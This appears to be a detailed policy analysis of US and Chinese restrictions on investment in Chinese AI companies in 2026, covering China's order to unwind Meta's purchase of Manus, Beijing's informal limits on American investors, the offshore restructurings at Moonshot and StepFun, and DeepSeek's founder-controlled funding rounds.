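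KSAT quotes Craig Singleton of the think tank FDD as saying that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". FDD also wants tighter limits on Chinese limited partners in American funds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new proposal aims to stop adversaries from using American investment to develop critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*).

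The exemptions fit the argument about contacts reasonably well. Someone who buys Alibaba shares on a stock exchange doesn't advise the company or find it engineers, and neither does a limited partner with a small stake in a fund. But the Treasury has listed plausible benefits without measuring them. A well-connected American investor may make a large difference to a young Chinese company, or the best investors may just pick companies that would have done well anyway.

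Critics can reply that China has plenty of capital of its own. DeepSeek, the best example, built the models that made it famous without outside investors, using money from the Chinese hedge fund its founder also runs. When it later took outside money, its investors included a Chinese state-backed fund. Investors from other countries can also supply money, as Saudi Arabia's Prosperity7 did when it invested in Zhipu. An American ban would then deprive American investors of profits without hurting China much.

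DeepSeek had an unusually rich founder, however, and a startup without one may need foreign backers more. The need also depends on where the company plans to sell. One that plans to sell mainly to Chinese customers can get advice and introductions from Chinese investors, who know that market better. Manus, which wanted customers in the West, had more use for a firm like Benchmark.

These internationally minded companies complicate the case for the ban, because they are also the most likely to leave China. American money helped Manus's Chinese team grow, but the team moved to Singapore and then sold itself to an American company. Beijing's decision to undo the sale suggests it thought that China, not the United States, was losing technology. If American rules had stopped Benchmark from investing, Manus might have stayed in China.

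The Treasury can't count on every Chinese startup to emigrate. An American investor in a company that stays in China has no way to stop the Chinese government from demanding its technology later. The Treasury gave this as a reason for treating civilian AI companies as a security concern. The risk of such demands is a better argument for restricting investment in companies with advanced models than for the proposed ban on funding almost any Chinese company with an AI product.

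Other governments will also affect how well the ban works. If European, Gulf and Asian investors remain free to fund Chinese AI, a startup that loses an American backer can look for one with similar experience from one of those regions. Rhodium expects Washington to use trade agreements to press its partners to adopt similar limits. China has also begun to restrict the same American investors.

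## China's order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus

In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to give up Manus, which Meta had bought four months earlier, even though Manus was by then a Singapore company. The order is China's best-known move against an American investor.

### From Beijing to Singapore

In April 2022, Manus founder Xiao Hong set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, where engineers developed the early version of the Manus agent. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023, according to Chambers' legal analysis of the case, *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. Manus launched in March 2025. That spring Benchmark led the $75 million funding round that US officials then questioned, and a Benchmark partner joined the board.

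In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. It also stopped serving customers in China, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

American investors often encourage moves like this. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that limited partners worry about exposure to China, so venture firms ask startups with Chinese founders to relocate key staff, close their Chinese operations and leave the Chinese market. Some contracts require the startup to buy back the investor's shares if regulators act against it. Benchmark's terms with Manus aren't public.

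Meta announced the purchase on December 29, 2025. Neither company disclosed the price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The deal closed that month, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations when China issued its order, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

### The order of April 27, 2026

On January 8, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it and other departments would assess whether the purchase complied with rules on export controls, trade in technology, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. It has not announced a finding on any of them. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

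Before the order, the Financial Times reported that two of the founders, Xiao and the chief scientist Ji Yichao, were restricted from leaving China, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed the two men and advised them to stay, but hadn't formally banned them from leaving. The Ministry of Commerce said on April 2 that it wasn't aware of the matter.

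The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, announced the decision on April 27 in a single sentence. Xinhua's English version, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), says the agency's review office decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The NDRC gave no reasons and didn't name Meta, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* noted. The law firm Morgan Lewis calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of China's security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

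### How the Chinese review works

The review rules took effect on January 18, 2021, and UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* has an English translation. The NDRC houses the review office and runs it with the Ministry of Commerce.

Foreign investors must file before they invest in military industries or near military sites, whatever the size of the stake. In other sensitive sectors, they have to file only if they gain "actual control". These sectors include "important" information technology and "key technologies", but the rules don't define either term, so an AI company can't tell from the rules whether it is covered.

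An investor has actual control if it owns more than half of the shares, or if it owns less but its votes can significantly affect decisions by the board or the shareholders. It also has control if it can otherwise significantly influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology.

This definition could cover some ordinary venture deals. Benchmark's $75 million round reportedly valued Manus at about $500 million. If that valuation included the new money, the investors together would have bought roughly 15% of the company. Chinese officials could decide that a board seat held with such a stake gives significant influence over the business, and treat it as control. Morgan Lewis warns minority investors about this, though nothing suggests that officials took that view of Benchmark.

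| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the deal needs a review | 15 working days |
| General review | 30 working days |
| Special review, if the deal may affect national security | 60 working days, which officials can extend |

The three stages add up to 105 working days, or about five months. The clock stops while the parties gather extra documents and restarts if they change their plan. The rules set no limit on the extension, although Morgan Lewis gives a limit of 60 working days. The parties can't close the deal while they wait, so a startup short of cash faces the same problem as in a long CFIUS review.

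Officials can clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If they prohibit a purchase that the investor has already made, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before. Officials can also demand a filing for a deal that nobody reported, and any company or member of the public can suggest a review. The rules contain no fines, only a negative entry on the offender's official credit record. Chinese law allows no appeal of the officials' decision to a court or a higher agency.

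It isn't public whether Meta or Manus filed. According to Chambers, officials probably discussed possible conditions with the companies before prohibiting the deal, because the rules provide for such talks.

### China's claim over a Singapore company

The rules apply to foreigners who invest "directly or indirectly" in China. Meta bought a company registered in Singapore, and officials never explained how that counted as investment in China.

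The simplest explanation would be that the Singapore company still controlled a business in China, so Meta bought that business indirectly. It is unclear whether the Singapore company did. Morgan Lewis writes that the founders had dissolved the original Chinese company. But 聯合新聞網's *拓陸市場？*, a Taiwanese news report from December 2026, describes the original Beijing company as having gone through both the blocked sale and the buyback, which would mean that it still existed.

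If nothing was left in China, the claim has to rest on Manus's past. Chambers argues that officials treated Manus as one continuous "project" that began in Beijing, moved to Singapore with much the same team and technology, and then passed to Meta. On this view, where the company is registered hardly matters. Chambers bases this partly on the order's wording, which it translates as the "foreign acquisition of the Manus project". In Xinhua's English version, however, the "project" is the acquisition itself, and the word may just be official jargon for a deal. Chambers accepts that its account is a reconstruction.

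The text of the 2021 rules doesn't settle whether they cover offshore transactions either. *China's New Measures on Security Review of Foreign Investments*, a law firm's memo on the rules, notes that earlier rules for China's free trade zones expressly covered such transactions, but it was unclear how far officials would apply the same approach under the new ones. There is no right of appeal, so no court will settle the question.

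China's order went further than Obama's 2016 order, which could prohibit only the purchase of Aixtron's American business. A more recent Chinese case seems closer to Aixtron. China stopped the Japanese investor SoftBank from buying the Swiss company ABB's robotics business for $5.4 billion because the sale included operations in China. *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that the two companies are considering leaving those operations out of the sale. Meta's purchase of Manus included no obvious Chinese part that the companies could have left out.

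Chambers compares the order with the American campaign against the video app TikTok. In 2020 the United States ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business, nearly three years after the purchase on which that business was built. Congress later passed a law forcing a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in a published judgment that explained the risks, whereas Manus got no explanation. TikTok also had American users and operations, so its connection to the United States was much clearer than Manus's connection to China.

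The legal argument may have mattered less than the pressure China could apply. Morgan Lewis lists sources of pressure that include a buyer's sales and suppliers in China, the founders' families there, and any remaining staff or customers. Meta sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters, although its social networks are blocked in China. Two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave the country. A buyer with no business in China and founders who were all abroad with their families would have much less reason to obey.

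### What lawyers think officials wanted to protect

Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers that officials had four concerns: technology, data, skilled staff and evasion of Chinese rules.

The technology was Manus's software for planning a task and dividing it among several AI models. Zhou suggests that its transfer to Meta may have needed an export licence. But according to Morgan Lewis, China's catalogue of restricted technologies had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. Chambers notes that the catalogue's entry on information processing covered only AI interfaces designed for Chinese and minority languages. Morgan Lewis thinks this gap is why officials used the investment review, which also let them undo a finished deal.

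In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce moved to close the gap. It proposed adding 23 AI fields to the catalogue and required exporters in those fields to register immediately, according to National Law Review's *China’s Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026).

The concern about data is harder to judge. Zhou refers to reports that Manus depended on large amounts of data connected to China. But Manus didn't offer its product there, according to Exame's *Em apenas 8 meses, Manus atinge receita de US$ 125 milhões* (2025), so it may have held little information about Chinese customers. Most of the staff had already left China when Meta bought the company. Officials could stop them from working for Meta as a team, but they would still have their knowledge.

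Evasion is the most convincing of the four. General models such as Claude can increasingly do the same office work as Manus, so losing this one product would hardly have crippled Chinese AI. But other founders could have copied its route by developing a product in China, moving to Singapore and selling to an American company. Officials described the purchase as an attempt to put China's technological base under a foreign company's control, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Financial Times report.

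The steps that reassure American investors can therefore alarm Chinese officials. Morgan Lewis points out that the reverse is also true. If an investor argues that a startup like Manus has left China, the US Treasury can now reply that China still has enough power over the company to cancel its sale.

### Taking Manus back out of Meta

Meta and Manus finished separating their operations in May 2026. Meta stopped sharing data with Manus, blocked Manus staff from Meta's internal systems and barred its own employees from using Manus for company projects, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*.

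On August 11, Manus announced that it had to delete some of the data that users had created since the day of the purchase. Those users had until August 23 to download a copy and could upload it again from August 25. Manus resumed independent operations on September 1.

Meta can return shares and delete files, but it can't undo what its engineers learned during at least four months of access to Manus. Manus did not explain in its public notices how the two companies divided their intellectual property. If officials mainly wanted to prevent a transfer of know-how, the order came late. It was better suited to keeping the company and its future products out of American ownership.

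### Who owns Manus now

In June, Manus's early investors were planning to buy the company back for the $2 billion that Meta had paid, according to Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, which cited The Information. They included the Chinese technology company Tencent and two venture firms, ZhenFund and HSG, the former Chinese arm of Sequoia. By July, Tencent was negotiating for the largest stake, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026).

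These investors and the founders bought the shares back at the same $2 billion valuation. Regulators wanted a strict return to the original position, so they didn't let new investors join, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*. The ownership still changed, because Benchmark, the American investor, kept its profit of several times its money and didn't buy back in. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest outside shareholder.

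On October 8, Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also taking part, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. Earlier press reports had put the valuation at $4 billion. At that price, $500 million would buy 12.5% of the company if the valuation included the new money, or about 11% if it didn't.

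Manus now belongs to its founders and a group of mainly Chinese investors, but it hasn't published their shares or rights. The Financial Times reported during the buyback talks that Tencent would remain a minority shareholder and that Manus would stay independent and keep operating from Singapore. Manus still had more than 100 employees there in December 2026. It is also hiring in Beijing and developing products for the Chinese market. Xiao has registered a new AI software company in Beijing, which he owns outright. Both founders attended a product launch in Singapore in September, and the limits on their travel have ended, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

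Manus's annualized revenue rose from more than $125 million in mid-December 2025, before the sale, to between $400 million and $500 million by June 2026. This is little evidence of the order's effect, because Manus was already growing by more than 20% a month before the sale. Six more months at 20% would have brought it to about $373 million (125 × 1.2^6). Meta also built Manus into its advertising systems, which may have helped, and no later figure shows how Manus has done on its own.

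Meta gave up a growing company. It had paid about 16 times Manus's annual revenue and sold the company back for four to five times annual revenue. Within a few months, investors valued Manus at about twice what Meta received.

### The loss of foreign buyers

Chinese officials defended the order in general terms. A Ministry of Commerce spokesman said in April that the government supports companies doing business across borders if they follow Chinese law and procedures. The Foreign Ministry added that China reviews foreign investment according to law. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a Chinese state media commentary, argued that AI companies could still go abroad.

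Chambers makes a fuller case for the order. Startups in China benefit from cheap engineers, cheap electricity and good infrastructure. If American companies then buy the best of these startups, China has paid part of the cost of developing them and loses the results. A large American buyer may also want to remove a future competitor. Other governments have used similar arguments to protect domestic industries, but these arguments are about industrial policy more than security.

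Critics worry about the order's effect on founders. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted a chilling effect across China's AI sector. Zhou advises founders and investors not to assume they can still sell a sensitive company to a foreign buyer. This matters even to startups that never receive a foreign offer, because venture investors make their money when they sell their shares. If they expect fewer bidders, they will pay less for those shares or choose other companies. The order came in the same month as the reported guidance for other Chinese startups to refuse American money.

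Manus's recovery is weak evidence against the critics. It already had fast-growing sales and rich Chinese backers who could repay Meta, and Lianhe Zaobao doubts that the next company in its position would do as well. The order could also encourage ambitious founders to leave China before they develop anything there, since officials would have less history in China to cite.

Leaving China has become harder since Manus moved to Singapore. A regulation on outbound investment that took effect on July 1, 2026, covers individuals living in China as well as companies. It lets officials conduct security reviews of investments abroad and of later transfers of the assets, according to Mondaq's *变与不变* (2026). Mint's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments, including offshore tech transfers* reports that it also extends export curbs to services, such as sending technical experts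 overseas. The NDRC's detailed rules took effect on December 1, according to Global Times' *China's revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect*. In the Manus case, officials had to treat a sale in Singapore as an investment in China. In a similar case now, they could review the company's move to Singapore when it happens, or review the later sale as a transfer of overseas assets.

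A stock market listing is the main alternative to a sale, but officials are restricting listings too. In November 2026, China's securities regulator told law firms that some startups with foreign parent companies must move their legal home to China before listing outside the mainland, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*. The requirement applies to startups that set up the foreign parent after new listing rules took effect in 2023. Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China so that it could list in Hong Kong, but nothing more has been reported about the plan.

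## China's limits on American investors, and state-backed funding of its AI startups

Three days before China ordered Meta to give up Manus, news reports said Chinese officials had also begun to limit American investment in AI startups that had never left China.

### The April guidance

On April 24, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other regulators had told several private technology companies to refuse American investment in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*, which carries Reuters' summary, lists Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, and its competitor StepFun among those companies. Regulators reportedly also wanted ByteDance to get clearance before approving any secondary share sale to an American investor. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells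 shares to another investor and the company receives no money, so this part of the guidance concerned ByteDance's ownership rather than its funding.

Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. The NDRC and the three companies didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said it wasn't familiar with the matter. In its next round, in May, Moonshot raised more than $2 billion from investors including the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned phone operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*. That fits Bloomberg's report but only weakly confirms it, because Moonshot had taken money from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent well before April.

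It is also unclear what counts as American money. Several of Moonshot's backers, including HSG and IDG, invested through dollar funds, which often have American limited partners. A strict reading of the guidance would cover these funds too, but officials don't seem to have applied it that strictly. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), again relaying Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported in May that the dollar funds could keep their stakes.

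For the largest developers, the guidance partly duplicated American law. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the biggest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The American outbound rule forbids investment above 10^25 operations, so American funds would have had to turn down some of these companies anyway. The guidance made more difference to startups with smaller models, which Americans could still legally fund.

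### The July talks and the October export rule

Reuters reported that in July China's Ministry of Commerce talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about both foreign access to Chinese models and the funding of AI startups. Limits on access have since appeared in a published draft, but China has published no rule that singles out American investors in AI startups.

Draft Announcement 48 of October 16 would add AI to China's export-control catalogue. It requires companies to register exports even before the final version takes effect, a requirement for which ChinaTalk found no precedent in earlier revisions. A company must register if it sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or if the technology's owner or "actual controller" becomes a foreign entity. The second condition would cover a sale like that of Manus.

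The draft covers the core technology of models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten best on one of several measures. No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size test applies only if the developer trained the model on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Weights already published are exempt, but the developer's training code and unreleased models are not.

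An American company that bought Moonshot would therefore trigger the registration requirement. An American fund that bought 3% and gained no control would not, at least under the triggers published so far, although the ministry can add others. The ministry said it aimed to prevent misuse of AI, for example in attacks on critical infrastructure, and didn't mention keeping foreigners out of funding rounds. The limits on small American stakes are still based on instructions that nobody outside the companies has seen.

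### Why companies follow unpublished instructions

A Chinese AI developer has to take the government's private instructions seriously, because it will soon need the state's permission for something else. Developers face rules on data security, privacy, algorithms and the registration of AI models, and they need the securities regulator's approval to list in Hong Kong. A founder who ignored the NDRC's guidance on a funding round might face no published penalty, but a later application might take a very long time.

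The requirements can be just as informal at the next stage. Moonshot's parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, which no published rule forbade in the spring of 2026. Yet the company told shareholders it would dismantle its foreign structure after Beijing made clear that an exemption was unlikely, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*, which relays a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources.

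Officials can also work through a company's advisers. The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) cites a November Financial Times report, based on three unnamed people, that the securities regulator had informally told investment banks about pausing stock market listings. A bank deals with the regulator repeatedly for different clients, so it has more to lose from a quarrel than any one startup does.

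Unwritten instructions also make exceptions easy. Momenta, a self-driving startup, won approval in June to list in Hong Kong with a Cayman parent, more than four months after the last company with a similar structure was approved. *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown* (Qi, 2026) describes a memo showing that the regulator had asked some other companies to restructure first. Founders hoping for the same treatment can't look up why Momenta received it. Outsiders also can't count how often the guidance stops a deal, because funds rarely announce that a startup has turned them away.

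### What an offshore parent is for

China limits foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet business. For about two decades, founders have used offshore holding structures to get around these limits and raise foreign money. The founder sets up a parent company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, and sells its shares to investors for dollars. The parent controls the business in China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all have Cayman parents, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*.

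The parent can control the business through subsidiaries that own it or, where the law restricts foreign ownership, through contracts. Under these contracts, Chinese citizens, often the founders, remain the registered owners of the operating company but sign over its profits and control of its main decisions to a subsidiary of the parent. Lawyers call the operating company a variable interest entity, or VIE. China's foreign investment law, in force since 2020, doesn't specify whether such a business counts as foreign-invested.

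As a result, a Chinese company's registered owners can differ greatly from the people who paid for it. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, owned about 79% of the mainland company on paper. But investors including Alibaba, Tencent, HSG and Meituan had put $2.2 billion into the offshore side, according to Caixin Global's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026). A good part of the "foreign" money therefore came from Chinese technology companies.

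Investors like the arrangement because they can sell shares in the parent for dollars and list it on a foreign exchange. Chinese officials have reason to dislike it because it makes control harder to trace, lets assets leave the country, and allows a foreign buyer to take over the parent without any change in the mainland company's registered owners. If the parent were a mainland company, any foreigner buying its shares would plainly be investing in China, so officials also wouldn't face the doubts about their authority that arose over Manus.

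### StepFun goes first

By May 2026, StepFun had begun to dissolve its foreign structure, while Moonshot was still consulting lawyers, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. The process usually takes six to twelve months and can make it harder to raise money from foreign investors afterwards.

StepFun probably had less to lose, since its backers included state-linked funds, investors from Shanghai, Tencent and the private equity arm of the insurer China Life. Caixin Global reports that regulators questioned why a company with so much domestic capital needed an offshore parent. The parent also made investing more complicated for the state-linked shareholders, who needed approval for outbound investment and had to follow special procedures for state assets to hold their stakes through the Cayman Islands.

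StepFun had finished the change by November, ahead of a planned listing in Hong Kong, according to *50 Milliarden*, wallstreet-online's German summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

### Moonshot's way back to China

Moonshot's restructuring is harder because Moonshot raised so much money offshore, over several rounds and from investors with different rights. The plan has three main steps, according to the same Wall Street Journal report, which again cites unnamed people. First, Moonshot would close its Cayman parent and buy back investors' shares in it. The investors would then put that money into the main operating company in mainland China in exchange for shares. Finally, the mainland company would list its shares in Hong Kong, where such shares are called H-shares.

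The price of the buyback is important, but no report gives it. If, for example, outside investors own a quarter of Moonshot, buying them out at the roughly $50 billion valuation from its latest round would cost about $12.5 billion, more than the roughly $9 billion the company had reportedly raised by August. Moonshot could pay that much only if the investors immediately reinvested the money. They might also owe tax on their gains, and a fund that paid the tax out of the proceeds would return with a smaller stake unless it added cash. A buyback at the original purchase price would require far less money, but investors would then want a promise that they could buy the new shares at an equally low price.

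钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), a Chinese business commentary on Moonshot AI's restructuring, lists three main difficulties: valuation, tax, and how a dollar fund will eventually sell its shares and get its money out of China. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*, a law firm's analysis, also says pressure on offshore parent companies is starting to affect how investors plan their exits.

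In August Moonshot was considering two ways for foreign shareholders to stay invested, according to Многословный (2026), in *ИИ-стартап Moonshot AI отложил выход на биржу из-за требований Пекина*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. Under one, a foreign fund would set up its own investment company in China to hold its Moonshot shares. Under the other, it would cash out its old stake and reinvest through a new Chinese structure. Moonshot had notified investors but had not made a final decision.

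Bloomberg's sources had earlier described a joint venture, meaning a mainland company with both Chinese and foreign owners. Either route could lead to one. The Wall Street Journal's sources said in November that investors might still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland.

American shareholders who reinvest would be buying new shares, which may need Beijing's approval under the April guidance. The American outbound rule could also forbid the purchase if Moonshot has trained a model above the computing limit. It isn't clear how either government would treat a swap of old shares for new ones. A listing would simplify reinvestment, since the American rule exempts ordinary publicly traded shares.

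Reports of the timing differ slightly. In September, sources told Reuters that Moonshot had to move its legal home to China before it could file for a listing, and that it had already filed confidentially (The Business Times, *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*). But two months later the restructuring was still not quite complete. Perhaps Moonshot changed its legal parent first and left the exchange of shares for later.

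### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek raised all its outside funding in mainland China, on terms that gave most investors no say in the company. Founder Liang Wenfeng held nearly 90% of DeepSeek before its first round, in June 2026. A second round, twice as large, closed in October.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
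| Valuation with the new money | More than $50 billion | 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion) |
| Largest contributors | Liang, 20 billion yuan; Tencent, 10 billion; battery maker CATL, 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, about 10 billion yuan each |
| Votes for investors | None, except for the national AI fund | None |
| Reported state share of the money | About 2% | 27% |

Most of these figures come from unnamed people. Reuters couldn't verify the terms of the first round, and DeepSeek hasn't commented on the amounts in the second. Estimates of the first valuation range from about 330 billion yuan to 400 billion yuan. The higher figure comes from one source cited in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

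The structure is better documented because it appears in China's company registry. In both rounds, most investors put their money into a limited partnership that owns shares in DeepSeek. They are limited partners, and the managing partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a small company 99% owned by Liang. Chengce supplied only 0.0001% of the capital in the second partnership, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, but it decides what the partnership does with its 17.265% of DeepSeek. That stake is close to the roughly 17.1% that 105.5 billion yuan would buy at a valuation of 615.5 billion, so the registry gives the leaked figures some support.

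Liang still owns about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). His voting power is greater because he also controls the votes on the partnerships' shares.

First-round investors also had to accept a five-year lock-up, so they can't sell before mid-2031. The lock-up suits Tencent or a battery maker better than a venture fund, which normally must return its backers' money within about ten years.

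Investors accepted these terms because DeepSeek had far more offers than it needed. It first sought 50 billion yuan in the second round and raised the target twice. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, a report in the Chinese business newspaper STAR Market Daily, says DeepSeek screened the investors itself and rejected one limited partner that several funds had been courting. Some investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned that the terms were not negotiable. They also received little information about the company. Some industrial companies could invest only by putting money into a venture fund, which then invested in the partnership.

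Liang's stated reason for these terms was to protect long-term research, though a government worried about foreign investors learning secrets might well approve of them too. He told investors that DeepSeek would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or beat human thinking, and keep releasing its technology openly. Some investors wanted DeepSeek to find more ways to charge its users, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, but they have no votes to make it do so.

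### The national AI fund and the growth of state money

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025, got better terms than the other investors in the first round. It put about 980 million yuan (roughly $150 million) directly into DeepSeek instead of into the partnership, and it kept its voting rights. It is also exempt from the lock-up, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

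These rights look weaker given how small the stake is. At the reported valuations, 980 million yuan bought between about 0.25% and 0.3% of DeepSeek. That share of the votes can't block anything while Liang controls most of the rest. The American government's golden share in US Steel also has hardly any economic value, but it carries vetoes over named decisions, and the Chinese fund isn't reported to have any. As a direct shareholder, the fund may be able to learn more about the company than a limited partner in Liang's partnership, and it can exit sooner. The fund had once considered leading the round, according to Mint, but Liang took that role with his own money.

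State investors supplied much more of the second round. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites media reports that put their share at 27%, or about 28 billion yuan. The registry again allows a rough check, using 杨's list of investors. China Mobile, China Telecom, Citic Securities, two vehicles of the investment bank CICC and a fund linked to China Life together provided about 25% of the partnership's capital. Adding an investment firm linked to the chipmaker SMIC brings the total to about 26%.

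The rise from 2% to 27% is less certain than it looks because the two figures count different things. The 2% counts only the national AI fund (0.98 of 51 billion yuan), whereas the 27% covers every investor that reporters identified as state capital. If state money also sat behind some of the private funds in the first round, the state's starting share was higher than 2%. The 2% is also lower because the total includes Liang's own 20 billion yuan; the national fund supplied about 3% of the outside money. Even so, state participation clearly grew a lot.

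The extra money gave state investors hardly any formal power. China Mobile and the others invested through the partnership, where they hold a little under 5% of DeepSeek (27% of 17.265%) and have no votes. According to 杨, one state-owned investor stayed out because it wouldn't enter such a structure, which suggests that the terms were a sacrifice for some of those that joined.

However, the Chinese government can influence DeepSeek in ways that don't depend on shareholder votes or state investment. The company plans to list in Shanghai, which requires regulators' approval, and has hired state-owned Citic Securities as an adviser, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Another part of Citic Securities is one of the larger investors in the second round. DeepSeek also works with Huawei to move more of its training onto Chinese chips, in line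 with Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency. In October, The Information reported that regulators were investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data security, according to The Standard.

### Did domestic money replace American money?

Moonshot had no visible trouble raising money after the April guidance. Its valuation rose by about two and a half times in five months:

| 2026 | Reported valuation | Annualised revenue |
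|---|---|---|
| April–May | $18 billion to $20 billion | $200 million |
| June | $30 billion | $300 million |
| August | $35 billion, including $3.5 billion of new money | $1 billion |
| October | About $50 billion | About $1 billion, with $2 billion expected by December |

The August round also raised far more than the $1 billion to $2 billion Moonshot first sought, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August*. If losing American investors had left Moonshot seriously short of money, its rounds should have been smaller, slower or at lower valuations.

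It is less clear how much American money needed replacing. American venture investors had been leaving China for years, and American rules had since barred them from funding the largest models. The reports on Moonshot name Chinese technology companies and dollar funds run by Chinese managers as investors, but don't give the share of the funds' money that came from Americans. DeepSeek had no American investors, so its rounds show that China has a lot of capital for a famous AI developer, but not that this capital replaced American money.

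The Chinese companies are still raising much less than American developers. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion across two rounds. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May alone, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round earlier in the year. Moonshot had raised about $5.5 billion in total by May, less than a tenth of Anthropic's round that month.

This gap may reflect limited access to chips rather than a shortage of money from Chinese investors. A Beijing-based analyst quoted by Outlook Business argued that Chinese developers can't buy the best American chips and so have no reason to match American computing budgets. DeepSeek and Moonshot both attracted more money than they set out to raise, which fits this explanation better. Moonshot was short of computing capacity when it paused new subscriptions in July.

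The companies may also miss the advice and contacts that American investors provide, and a valuation wouldn't directly show that loss. Moonshot at least has other ways into Western markets. It works with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, according to its head of international business, cited by wallstreet-online. An American cloud provider can sell access to a Chinese model without owning a stake in the company that made it.

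None of this shows what the guidance did, because the AI boom was pushing valuations up at the same time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July and did well against leading American models. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) describes the company trying to list while investors were excited about it. Moonshot's revenue grew even faster than its valuation, which went from about 100 times annualised revenue in June to about 50 times in October. Anthropic, which faced no comparable limit on American money, also rose about two and a half times in value between February and May.

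Measuring the guidance's effect on Moonshot's valuation would require knowing what the company would have been worth with American bidders in the same months. A similar Chinese developer that did not receive the guidance would be a useful comparison, but it is hard to find one because nobody has published a list of the companies that did. Moonshot was also changing its legal structure and preparing to list, either of which could have affected its price. The companies with well-reported funding rounds are also the most successful ones, and a small startup that closed a few months after losing its only American backer would probably not have made the news.

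The boom may end, which would make the effect of the limits on American investors easier to see. The Business Times reported that by November shares in Z.AI, the first of the Chinese model developers to soar after listing, had fallen more than 85% from their June peak, and shares in its rival MiniMax were below their issue price. If private Chinese investors pull back too, startups that can't take American money will have fewer investors to approach, and the state's share of their funding could grow without any new policy.

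## The United Kingdom and the European Union: AI as a screened sector

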